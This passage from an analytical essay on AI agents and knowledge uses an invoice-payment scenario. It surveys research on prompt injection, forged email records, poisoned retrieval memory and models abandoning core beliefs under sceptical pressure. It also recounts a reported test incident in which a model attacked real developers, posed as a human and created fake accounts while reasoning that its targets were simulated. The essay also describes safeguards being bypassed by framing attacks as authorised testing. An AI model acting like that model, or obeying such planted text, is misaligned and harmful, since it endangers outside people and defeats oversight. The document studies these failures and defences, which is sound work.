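If d is one in a thousand, this comes to about 65.05%, too small a difference to notice. If d is one in ten, it comes to about 60.4%. The experiment measures the two percentages used in this calculation, but not d. Shah and Ozgur call their result a lower bound on vulnerability. That is reasonable if an attacker already controls the top result, since that attacker could plant more than one article, but it is not a lower bound on how often agents go wrong in daily work. A thief has good reason, though, to make d much higher than its average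 for an invoice of 20,000 pounds.

### Forged records

Choi and colleagues, who devised the email that a model reads as two emails, tested how often such forgeries work on six models. Depending on the model, the attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on records in JSON, a common format for data such as emails, and 33.3% to 100% of the time on the underlying structure of web pages.

The forged punctuation didn't have to be exact. When a mail tool finds a quotation mark in the body of an email, it can add a symbol that marks it as ordinary text. A conventional program would then read the text as one email, but the models often treated the marked punctuation as a real boundary and read it as two. Choi and colleagues also got working products, including coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to accept forged records. In one demonstration, an agent mistook a stranger's comment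 on a software project for one by the project's maintainer. All three companies acknowledged the problems.

Choi and colleagues attacked agents protected by recent defences. Hidden commands succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but forged records succeeded up to 50% of the time. An agent can therefore be very good at refusing strangers' orders and still be easy to deceive about who said what.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof concerned a genuine situation and a fraudulent one that look identical to the agent after every check. The agents in these experiments mostly faced an easier problem. A simple program could detect the trace that the forged email left in the context, and people with the same search tool usually rejected Shah and Ozgur's false articles. A more competent agent could avoid both mistakes without any new source of evidence.

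### Hidden commands

The largest set of attacks comes from a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In 18 scenarios the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping or finance, in 15 it worked on software, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen. Entrants controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a web page, and had to use it to make the agent take a specified harmful action. Usually, they also had to keep the agent from mentioning this in its final message to the user.

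Entrants in the competition attempted 271,588 attacks, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so they had not run out of weaknesses to exploit when it ended. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who can make 200 attempts should expect about one success.

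The competition measured obedience more than belief. An agent could know the supplier's account number and still send the money elsewhere because it followed a hidden command. The concealment requirement raises a question about the user's knowledge rather than the agent's, since the user relies on the agent's account of what it has done. If the closing message describes a routine payment, the user is like someone whose normally honest friend has left out the important part this time.

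Dziemian and colleagues made the attackers' job easier than usual. Entrants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to guess or find out this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable these models are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. They didn't study attackers who adapt over several turns.

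Developers now publish their own figures for newer models. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October results for that model, which scored 99.99% against commands typed directly to it and 97.13% against commands hidden in outside material. If the lower score is the share of attacks the model resisted, about one in 35 succeeded. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks recorded at the time on a benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition.

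These numbers come from different tests, so a buyer can't use them to decide which model is safest. Even for one model, the figure depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

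The growth from 17.8% to 78.6% is slower than it would be if every attempt had the same independent chance. In that case, twenty attempts would be enough for

1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁰ ≈ 98%

Attacks probably failed repeatedly on some targets and succeeded early on others. A company whose payment task was easy to attack would underestimate its risk if it relied on an average across all targets.

A score of zero is also hard to interpret. A benchmark can show that an attack method works, but failed attacks rule out only the methods tested. The security company PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model was vulnerable even though it had resisted every attack in the other benchmarks.

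### Beliefs from training

An attacker who publishes a fabricated page today can't change what a model learned in training last year, so an agent might use its trained-in beliefs to judge what it reads, as people do when they dismiss a report that contradicts what they already know.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested how firmly models hold five core beliefs: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that people landed on the moon, that evolution is true, that the Earth is not flat, and that 2 + 2 = 4. In each conversation, they challenged a belief 20 times without offering evidence against it. In some challenges, they appealed to friendship and trust. In others, they argued that a model cannot know such things because it only has statistical patterns from texts it cannot check.

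All eight models from October 2025 gave in, typically after three to eight turns. The eight successors that Sokol and colleagues tested in February 2026 held out longer. Models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 often rejected the appeals to friendship, but the newer models also eventually gave in to arguments about knowledge.

Those arguments closely resemble the sceptic's. A model would concede that it couldn't verify its sources, then withdraw its claim about the shape of the Earth. A fallibilist would accept the concession and keep the claim. Sokol and colleagues report that no model took this position when it gave in. A thief could exploit this weakness by truthfully telling any agent that it cannot prove its stored account number is correct.

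This is mainly a test of adherence, one of the conditions on knowledge. Each claim stays true throughout, as the dictator's death did in Harman's story, and the question is whether the model still believes it when someone denies it. Sokol and colleagues count a model as giving way if it either endorses the falsehood or suspends judgement. When handling a payment, an agent that suspends judgement can telephone the supplier, while one that endorses the falsehood pays the thief. Sokol and colleagues don't separate the two responses in their summary of the results.

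The experiment also counts a model as giving way at a given turn if it did so in any of five runs. A model with only a 20% chance of giving way in each run would have a 67% chance of being counted (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). The experiment therefore shows that these beliefs can give way, but not how often they do. Sokol and colleagues did not test people, who might also do badly after 20 rounds of sceptical argument. It is also unclear whether the models changed their minds in any deep sense. After agreeing that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o explained day and night by a sun circling overhead. Someone who believed the claim would reason from it this way, but so would a model that was playing along.

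Documents can override what a model learned in training even when they contain no argument. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and adds them to the model's context before it answers. Misleading documents overrode correct knowledge from training and made the models overconfident. Their confidence rose noticeably even when only some of the documents were misleading.

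### When the facts change

An agent that never revised its beliefs would do very well in most of these experiments. Suppose it learned in training that the supplier's account ends in 4417 and ignores everything it has read since. Forged pages and clever arguments won't change its belief, but if the supplier changes banks, the agent will keep sending money to the old account. Its belief was insensitive to the truth all along, and tests with forged pages would never have revealed this.

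Shah and Ozgur, Choi and colleagues, Dziemian and colleagues, and Sokol and colleagues all kept the relevant facts fixed and tried to mislead the models about them or give the models orders. This is the obvious way to study attacks, but it doesn't test whether an agent recognizes a real change, such as a supplier switching banks, which a company also needs its agent to do.

The missing test would be easy to run in a synthetic world. Researchers could generate the same world twice with one fact changed, have every honest article report the new fact, and see whether the agent's answer changed too. Shah and Ozgur already asked GPT-5 each question four times without tools and discarded any question it answered correctly at least twice, so its correct answers must have come mostly from the articles. If the facts had been different, the articles would have been different, and the model would have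 had no memory of the original answer. This is indirect evidence that the model's answers depend on the facts, but only in invented worlds, because an agent asked about a real supplier may have an old number in memory.

Experiments that set documents against trained-in knowledge do not test a model's sensitivity to a fact, because they change the document and leave the fact unchanged. When researchers replace a true statement in a document with a false one, a model that follows the document makes a mistake. If the fact had changed and the document reported it, the model would receive the same text, and following it would be right. *RAG-Stress* (2026) cites a study of such conflicts whose title contrasts an "adaptive chameleon" with a "stubborn sloth". Neither a model that readily adopts what documents say nor one that keeps to its trained-in knowledge would be suitable for paying a company's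 invoices.

A better experiment would include both kinds of change. In one condition, a single page gives a new account number while the independent sources keep the old one. In the other, the independent sources all give the new number. A good agent would adopt the new number only in the second condition. But just after a supplier really changes banks, its own page may be the only one with the new number, and a thief who alters that page produces the same evidence. No agent can tell these cases apart by reading, so researchers should give credit for asking the supplier.

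Of the work Sokol and colleagues mention, Belief-R comes closest to such a test. It is an earlier set of reasoning problems in which new evidence sometimes calls for a different conclusion and sometimes doesn't. Even large models did little better than chance. They changed some answers too readily and failed to change others when they should have. If agents have the same fault, training them to resist forgeries could replace the first error with the second.

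### Poisoned memory

An agent may consult the company's document store, which holds items such as old invoices and notes from earlier jobs, before it searches the web. An attacker who gets text into this store can reach the agent whenever it looks something up there.

A few fabricated passages can be enough to change a model's answer. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) cites a study in which ten planted passages, 0.04% of a collection, had a 98.2% success rate at being retrieved. That figure shows only that the passages reached the model's context, not that they affected its answers. The software vendor Respan describes a 2025 experiment called PoisonedRAG, in which researchers wrote five texts for each target question and added them to a knowledge base of millions. The texts steered the model's answer 90% of the time.

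These results clearly illustrate Harris's difficulty about where an environment begins and ends. Forgeries are so rare in the whole collection that they seem irrelevant, but they are nearly always among the texts the agent retrieves for the attacker's target question. This is because retrieval software selects texts that match the question, and the attacker wrote the forgeries to match it.

An agent that keeps its own notes can also record false information in them by accident. Suppose it reads a forged page in January and writes down that the supplier's account ends in 9052. In February it finds the note and pays without searching the web. By then the forged page may have disappeared, and unless the note says where the number came from, the agent can't tell that it came from a stranger. If the agent trusts its notes as readily as people trust their memories, it will keep believing the false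 number after a single deception. If the supplier sends an invoice every month, one forgery could divert a year of payments, but an experiment that counted deceptions would record only one.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of the public web for hidden commands aimed at AI systems. Its researchers searched for typical phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. They then used the Gemini model to sort the matches by intent and checked the results by hand. Many of the early matches were articles explaining prompt injection. Most of the real commands were pranks, attempts to make AI systems recommend a business, or requests that they go away. A few were crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The number of malicious commands grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

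That increase is relative, so it doesn't show how likely an agent is to meet one of these pages. Common Crawl also omits most social media. More importantly for the payment case, the researchers were looking for commands, so they would have missed content attacks. We therefore can't use the scan to estimate d, the share of questions for which a convincing false page comes first.

Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on real websites. In both, the attackers pushed a fake site up the search results and hid text in it for AI agents to read. One site imitated software documentation and included instructions for agents to buy a three-dollar licence. Zscaler tested its own agent on the site in a closed environment, using 26 different models, and four made the payment.

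The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged it legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site as a reference, no model was fooled. This directly tests whether an agent's belief that a site is genuine is sensitive, and the two models passed only when they had evidence that didn't come from the forger.

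The four models that paid did so in a test. According to SC Media, the wallet named on the site had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested, so there is no sign that any company's agent paid. Amit Banker of Zscaler suspects that the attackers kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits that companies set for agents.

If so, small payments are less safe than they seem. A thief who has to forge a separate page for each supplier will probably ignore a florist who is owed 40 pounds. But if one page can fool many agents, the thief can profit by taking three dollars from each, and a company that checks only its large invoices would never notice.

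## Whether an agent must know before it acts

Some philosophers hold that nobody should act on a claim without knowing it. Others think only the probabilities and possible losses matter. In Zscaler's tests, four models paid three dollars to a fake software site. Since the site was fake, none of them knew it was genuine. Still, an agent might reasonably risk three dollars on a site that is probably genuine, though few companies would risk 20,000 pounds on the same evidence.

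### The knowledge norm

*Knowledge and Action* (Hawthorne and Stanley, 2008) starts from the way people criticise one another. In one example, Hannah leads Sarah down the wrong street to a restaurant on a hunch, and Sarah complains that Hannah didn't know the restaurant was there. In another, a head chef tells an assistant to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. If the assistant takes it out without knowing whether it is done, that is a mistake, even if the cake turns out perfect.

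They conclude that people should use a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it. They add that anyone who knows a claim may use it as a reason when the choice depends on it, meaning that the best option if the claim is true differs from the best option if it is false. Whether to pay the invoice depends in this way on whether the account ends in 4417, so the agent may reason "the account ends in 4417, so I will pay" if it knows the number, but not otherwise.

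In the crowded version of the payment case, where nine of the ten pages are forgeries, most of the theories imply that the agent doesn't know the number. The agent therefore breaks the norm by paying, even when it has opened the genuine page and the money reaches the supplier. Hawthorne and Stanley would probably excuse it, because they think breaking the norm is excusable when someone had every reason to think they knew, but not when they knew that they didn't.

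Excuses protect the norm from many counterexamples, but they also show how little the norm can guide an agent. The context contains the same tokens in the clean and crowded versions, so an agent that pays in one will pay in the other. Excuses also don't always satisfy the person harmed by the mistake. Hawthorne and Stanley imagine a woman who remarries five years after her husband goes missing in a war, reasonably assuming that he is dead. If he comes home, he may still complain that she didn't know. A company that has lost 20,000 pounds could make the same complaint about its agent.

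Designers of distributed systems have a similar principle, which Kuznets credits to Moses and calls the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle. If φ must be true whenever machine a performs an action, then a must know φ whenever it performs that action. For a machine that chooses its actions by looking at its record, this follows from the definition of knowledge as truth in every matching run:

1. Suppose the company requires that the agent never pay into account 4417 unless that number is right.
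2. Suppose that in some run the agent pays without knowing that the number is right.
3. By the definition, there is another run in which the agent has the same record and the number is wrong.
4. The agent chooses by its record, so it pays in that run too and breaks the requirement.

A language model chooses partly by chance, so in step 4 we can conclude only that it might pay. Even that possibility violates a requirement that it never pay wrongly.

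Moses's principle and the knowledge norm use different standards of knowledge. A fallibilist can say that in the clean version, the agent knows the number and may pay. But Theorem 12 implies that, by the standard of matching runs, an agent that an attacker can completely deceive never knows such a thing. Such an agent can't guarantee that it will never pay a thief unless it pays no invoices at all, so a company that wants any invoices paid has to accept some rate of error.

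### Acting without knowledge, and checking what one knows

People often act sensibly without knowledge. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes Mary, who acts on the belief that Fred is to the left, and Alexandre, who acts on the belief that Veronique will turn up, though neither knows that their belief is true. Schwarz thinks both are rational and wouldn't blame them if they were wrong, because people usually have to choose without knowing what will turn out best. Engineers even rely on some claims they know are false, such as Newton's laws, which are close enough to the truth for building a bridge.

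Hawthorne and Stanley reply that in cases like Mary's, people can act on something else they do know. A driver at a fork may not know that the restaurant is to the left, but may know that it is probably to the left, or that three of five people pointed that way. Similarly, the agent could know that it found 4417 on a page near the top of the search results, and that such pages are nearly always right. It could then pay on the basis of what it knows, without claiming to know the number.

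This reply keeps the norm but makes it much less restrictive. The agent may now pay based on a probability, as long as it knows what the probability is. An attacker can make that condition hard to meet, but the norm no longer requires the agent to know where the money is going.

Jessica Brown argued against the other half of the view, that knowing something is enough to justify acting on it. In her example from 2008, a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and knows which kidney is diseased. Before operating in the afternoon, she checks the patient's records anyway. A student asks whether she has forgotten. A nurse answers that of course she knows, but she shouldn't operate without checking, because it would be terrible to remove the wrong kidney.

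Hawthorne and Stanley treat knowledge as giving a claim a probability of 1. On this view, if the surgeon knows which kidney to remove, she has no chance of being wrong, and checking the records wastes her time. In a milder case, they accept that someone who knows they turned off the coffee pot, but feels anxious after leaving the house, shouldn't go back to look, although we would forgive them for it. This is much less plausible for the surgeon. A hospital would discipline her for skipping the check even if she had known the answer. A company could likewise require a phone call before every large payment without implying that its agent never knows an account number.

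In *Knowledge and Practical Reason* (2008), Brown argues that when we criticise what someone did, we may be judging their character, their beliefs, their reasoning or the act itself, and that these judgements can differ. She concludes that the knowledge norm is too uncertain to support controversial claims about knowledge.

### When higher stakes remove knowledge

Some philosophers claim that whether someone knows a thing depends partly on how much they stand to lose by being wrong, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argued for it in 2002. As Hawthorne and Stanley state Fantl and McGrath's principle, someone who knows p should rank their options exactly as they would if p were given, so if they should rank them differently, they don't know p.

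Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.5% chance that 4417 is wrong, and that holding a payment costs the company 50 pounds. If the number were certain to be right, the agent should always pay. On a 200 pound invoice, the expected loss from paying a thief is 0.5% of 200, or 1 pound, so it should still pay. On a 20,000 pound invoice, the expected loss is 100 pounds, so it should hold. By the principle, the agent may know the number when it pays the small invoice in the morning but not when the large one arrives in the afternoon, although it has lost no evidence and is no less confident.

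This explains the surgeon's behaviour differently from Brown. With a patient on the table, the stakes are so high that the surgeon no longer knows which kidney to remove, and she regains that knowledge by reading the records. If so, the nurse is wrong to say that the surgeon knows before she has read them.

It also has the strange consequence that an agent can lose knowledge by gaining a way to check it. Suppose the chance of error is 0.1%, so that the expected loss from paying the large invoice is 20 pounds and the agent should pay instead of holding. The company now gives the agent a telephone, and a 5 pound call would expose most forgeries. The agent should make the call, even though the call would waste money if 4417 could be taken as correct. On this view, then, acquiring a telephone has stopped the agent from knowing the account number. Fantl and McGrath could answer that saying someone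 knows something means saying they needn't check further, and that whether they need to check depends on how easy checking is. That may well be one purpose of the word "know", but the consequence is still odd.

Hawthorne and Stanley accept Fantl and McGrath's principle but reverse the explanation. They think relying on the number is irrational because the agent doesn't know it, whereas Fantl and McGrath imply that the agent doesn't know it because relying on it would be irrational. They also object that small doubts add up. Someone may be sure enough that each of two laws is in force to ignore the risk of a fine under either, yet not sure enough to ignore the risk of both fines. On Fantl and McGrath's approach, they could know that each law is in force without knowing that both are. I think this is more a fair description of the problem than an objection when a company pays invoices in batches.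 If each of 100 account numbers has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 39%.

### Counting the costs

Schwarz's alternative is to look at the evidence and choose an option with a good chance of success and a fairly low cost, whether or not one knows anything. Let x be the probability that the account number belongs to a thief. Paying a thief loses 20,000 pounds. Holding the payment costs 50 pounds, for a late fee and a manager's time. The expected costs are

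pay: 20,000x

hold: 50

Paying is cheaper when x is below 50 ÷ 20,000, or 0.25%.

Now suppose the agent can telephone the supplier for 5 pounds. The call exposes 90% of forgeries, in which case the company holds the payment, and it never casts doubt on a genuine number. The expected cost is

call: 5 + x(0.1 × 20,000 + 0.9 × 50) = 5 + 2,045x

Calling is cheaper than paying unchecked when x is above 5 ÷ 17,955, or about 0.028%, and cheaper than holding when x is below 45 ÷ 2,045, or about 2.2%.

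| Chance of forgery | Pay unchecked | Call first | Hold | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | £2.00 | £5.20 | £50 | Pay |
| 0.1% | £20.00 | £7.05 | £50 | Call |
| 1% | £200.00 | £25.45 | £50 | Call |
| 5% | £1,000.00 | £107.25 | £50 | Hold |

These results explain why the surgeon should check the records, whether or not she already knows which kidney to remove. A glance takes almost no effort, and removing the wrong kidney would be a disaster, so she should look even if she is almost certain.

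In one of Hawthorne and Stanley's main examples, someone holds a ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a prize of 5,000 dollars, reasons that it will lose, and sells it for a cent. They say this is absurd because the seller doesn't know that the ticket will lose. But the ticket is worth 50 cents on average, so a cent is a bad price whatever the seller knows, and this weakens the example.

Their better example is someone who is offered five dollars for a lottery ticket worth two, and accepts because "I will lose". This is a good sale made for a bad reason. Expected cost alone doesn't capture the mistake, because it ranks actions and not reasons. The mistake can matter when an agent keeps notes. If the agent rightly pays a 200 pound invoice on fairly weak evidence, but records the number without its doubt, it may later rely on that note to pay 20,000 pounds.

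### When the stakes change the odds

Thieves prefer large invoices, so the chance of forgery rises with the size of the loss, though the table treats the two separately. Going by the average rate of one forgery in 10,000 lookups (0.01%), the agent should pay without calling. But if that forgery targeted one of only 20 invoices for more than 15,000 pounds, the rate among those invoices was 5%, and the agent should hold all 20.

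One theft is very little evidence for either figure, and a record with no thefts would be no better. The company would need nearly 11,000 invoices for 20,000 pounds without a forgery to be 95% confident that the chance of forgery on such an invoice is below 0.028%. Few companies pay that many, and thieves could change their habits before the company reached that number.

Calling can deter thieves, but if calls expose only 90% of forgeries, a page that costs 5 pounds to publish still brings a thief an expected 2,000 pounds. So the company can't assume that calling will make forgeries rarer. It has to estimate x from what thieves could gain under the new policy, because its records cover only the old one.

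### Planning for the worst case

A company that can't estimate the chance of forgery could ignore it and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the agent pays without checking, the company may lose 20,000 pounds. If it calls first, the company may lose 20,005, because the call sometimes misses a forgery. If it holds the payment, the company loses 50. By this rule, the agent holds every payment, and being able to call makes no difference because calls aren't perfect.

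Holding 1,000 invoices of this size, as the strict rule requires, would cost 50,000 pounds, and the suppliers would soon complain. If one of the 1,000 were a forgery, calling about every invoice would cost about 7,000 pounds in total, including the expected loss to the thief, or about a seventh as much. The strict rule is cheaper only when more than 2.2% of the invoices are forgeries.

A more moderate rule is to set a ceiling on the chance of forgery and plan for the worst case within it. With a ceiling of 1%, the worst expected costs are 200 pounds for paying, 25.45 for calling and 50 for holding, so the agent should call. With a ceiling of 5%, it should hold. Designers of distributed systems do something similar when they assume that at most f machines are faulty. The agent's decision depends mostly on the ceiling, which the company has to base on what a forgery costs, who could publish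 one and how much they would gain.

Safety and the cost calculation partly overlap because both depend on the facts that determine how easily a forgery could have reached the agent. Considering near misses helps the company estimate x when no money has been misdirected, since a perfect record may only reflect luck with the search index.

Sensitivity also appears in the calculation as the 90% chance that the call exposes a forgery. Rereading the page would expose almost no forgeries, so it isn't worth doing at any value of x. Adherence appears as the chance of accepting a genuine number. If the call wrongly cast doubt on 4% of genuine numbers, each call would cost about 2 pounds more.

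Once the company has these probabilities, it gains nothing by asking whether the agent's belief is safe. Safety uses one standard for what could easily have happened, but the probability at which a call becomes worthwhile depends on the invoice amount. That probability is about 0.028% for an invoice of 20,000 pounds and about 3.7% for one of 200 pounds.

### An agent that thinks it is in a test

Developers also give agents fabricated inputs when they test them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that none of the models examined could reliably tell from records of real use. An agent handling an invoice might therefore suspect that the supplier, the bank and the money are all invented, and skip the telephone call because it believes no one could lose real money.

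Calling still has the lowest expected cost however confident the agent is that it is in a test, short of certainty. If everything is invented, then paying, calling and holding all cost nothing, so a higher chance of a test lowers their expected costs in the same proportion. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it is in a test, and that the chance of forgery is 1% if it isn't. The expected costs fall to a hundredth of what they were, to 2 pounds for paying, about 25 pence for calling and 50 pence for holding.

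The suspicion that a situation is a test matters only if the agent expects to gain something in the test by acting in a way that would do harm in reality. Such a case arose in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, during a test in which models had to break into a practice network and retrieve protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately connected the agents to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs.

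Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) describes the most serious run. The instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route into the network. After trying permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, expecting a machine on the practice network to download it. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. The model emailed them posing as a human user, then created a false account to vouch for the code. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

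Mythos 5 correctly believed it was in a test, but it wrongly inferred that the developers it met were part of the test and called them "personas". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model made this inference even though it thought GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably genuine.

### Whether a false belief explains the attack

If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the developers were invented, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. AISI (2026) reported experiments on this in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes them in full. The researchers took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on in a long task, at the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, and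 added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator producing the tool results, or asked it about the situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But telling it that the target was real did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

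A mistaken belief alone therefore doesn't explain what the model did, and an order changed its behaviour far more than the facts did. It is also hard to say what the model believed, in the functional sense, because it said the maintainer was real when asked but acted as if he didn't matter when it went back to work.

Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But the gap was clear in only three models when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. Between 11% and 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm, depending on the model.

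Anthropic's replays suggest that information about the target can matter if the model considers it before settling on a plan. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might come to harm. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that a kind of momentum had built up. These results don't contradict AISI's, because Järviniemi and colleagues intervened when the model already had its malicious code ready.

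The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were also poor. In 90% of its answers to that question, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was about as likely to be there if the maintainer was real. In 34% of answers, it argued that the exercise must have a solution and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes that attacking him was the solution. In 12%, it took the year 2026 as a sign that the setting was artificial, although it really was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model's reasoning is biased towards conclusions that let it finish its task, but lacked the information about its training to confirm this.

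### When "this is not real" is a reason to act

By Hawthorne and Stanley's norm, Mythos 5 could not properly use "the maintainer is simulated" as a reason, because the claim was false and nobody can know a falsehood. Given the evidence it had seen, it also had little excuse for doing so. Even if a sceptic is right that an agent can't know other people are real, it doesn't follow that Mythos 5 could assume the maintainer wasn't real.

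Claude had a better excuse in an earlier set of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which the people running a test told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude had good reason to trust them. But Anthropic found that it tended to ignore or misread evidence that the internet was real. That evidence was a defeater, so after seeing it Claude was no longer justified in relying on the instructions.

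An agent can also be right that its inputs are invented. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated challenges that gave them the chance to attack outsiders. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, which they were. They also cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model showed awareness of being in a simulation during internal use. The two figures come from different measures and settings, but suppose that one model had both rates, and that one in 1,000 of its tasks was a test. When it said that its situation was simulated, the probability that it was right would be

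(0.001 × 0.89) ÷ (0.001 × 0.89 + 0.999 × 0.0076) ≈ 10%

If tests are rare, even a model that is good at recognising them would usually be wrong when it thought it had found one. It would be right much more often about hacking challenges, because most of them are tests. But AISI's challenge was also a test, and the developers involved were real.

The attack would have been unacceptable even if the agent had been right that its target was not real. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 32% of runs, and Mythos 5 did so in 60%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that GPT-6 Astra's attacks were outside the limits of its task even in a simulated world. If an agent should stay within those limits whether the target is real or invented, it can decide not to attack without knowing which it is.

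It is more useful for an agent to ask whether it has permission to attack a target than whether the target is real. Security testers regularly attack a company's live systems with its consent, so a real target can be legitimate. The agent needs good evidence that the owner or the people running the test have authorised this target, and signs that its surroundings are artificial don't provide that evidence.

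Suspecting a test can also make an agent behave better. The newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, with Opus 5 delivering malicious code in 1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But they also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at noticing tests. A company choosing an agent to pay its invoices has the same problem if the agent calls suppliers to check an invoice only when it thinks the invoice was made up for a test.

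Attackers can also pass off real actions as tests. Bot Mutiny summarises a WIRED report that four hacking groups got around the safeguards of Anthropic's and DeepSeek's models, often by presenting their work as authorised security testing. A thief could try this on the paying agent by planting a notice that the payment system is in test mode and no real money will move. An agent that believed the notice would have no reason to check the account number, and could send the thief 20,000 pounds of real money.

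## Agent designs that resist fabricated content, and what each secures

A planted notice that the payment system is in test mode can do harm without any hidden command if the agent believes it. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, deals mainly with commands. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as orders. If an email contains instructions, Claude should take that into account and then do what the people it works for want. Anthropic also advises Claude to trust an information channel only as far as the channel is secure. This is sensible, but an agent that follows it perfectly must still work out how far to trust a particular web page. Engineers have therefore moved some of this work into the software around the model, where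 text on a page can't change the rules.

### Signatures and provenance

A supplier that wants to sign its statements digitally creates a pair of keys. It keeps one secret and gives the other to its customers.

1. The supplier writes "On 3 March, our account ends in 4417" and uses the secret key to compute a signature for exactly those words.
2. The company's software checks the words and the signature against the public key.
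3. If anyone has changed a digit, or signed with a different key, the check fails.

This makes the agent's belief that the supplier issued the statement sensitive to forgery and gives the agent the evidence about the author that Fricker requires. In the crowded version of the payment case, the agent would reject the nine forged pages and accept the tenth. In the forged-but-true version, it would reject the thief's page even though its number is right.

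A signed statement can still be false. A clerk at the supplier can sign a statement with a typing error, and the web designer in the idle attacker version could sign a false number if his job gave him the secret key. Signatures on old statements stay valid after a supplier changes banks, so the company also needs the statement's date.

The company must also have the right public key. If the agent takes the key from the page it is checking, a thief can supply his own key, and his forgeries will pass every check. Similarly, a secure web connection shows that a page came from a certain address, but a thief can register an address that looks like the supplier's. Signatures still help, because the company can get the key once, when it signs the contract, and use it for every later invoice.

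Even without signatures, software can record some facts about a message's origin that its sender can't alter. *Trident* (2026) proposes a design in which an email agent trusts the sender's address as the mail server recorded it and treats the message body as untrusted. The agent would then not accept a fake sender line in the body as evidence of who sent the message.

If the company accepts only signed account numbers, it can't pay honest suppliers that don't sign. But if it also accepts unsigned ones, the thief can send a fake number without a signature. A missing signature is a warning only when the company knows that this supplier always signs.

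### Reading each document separately

When a system puts ten retrieved passages into one context, a single false passage can change the whole answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, designed a system called RobustRAG that gives each passage a limited say:

1. The software retrieves ten passages.
2. It shows the model one passage at a time with the question, and tells it to answer "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
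3. It extracts the keywords from each answer, counting a keyword once per answer however often it appears.
4. It discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
5. It asks the model the question again, supplying the remaining keywords and none of the passages.

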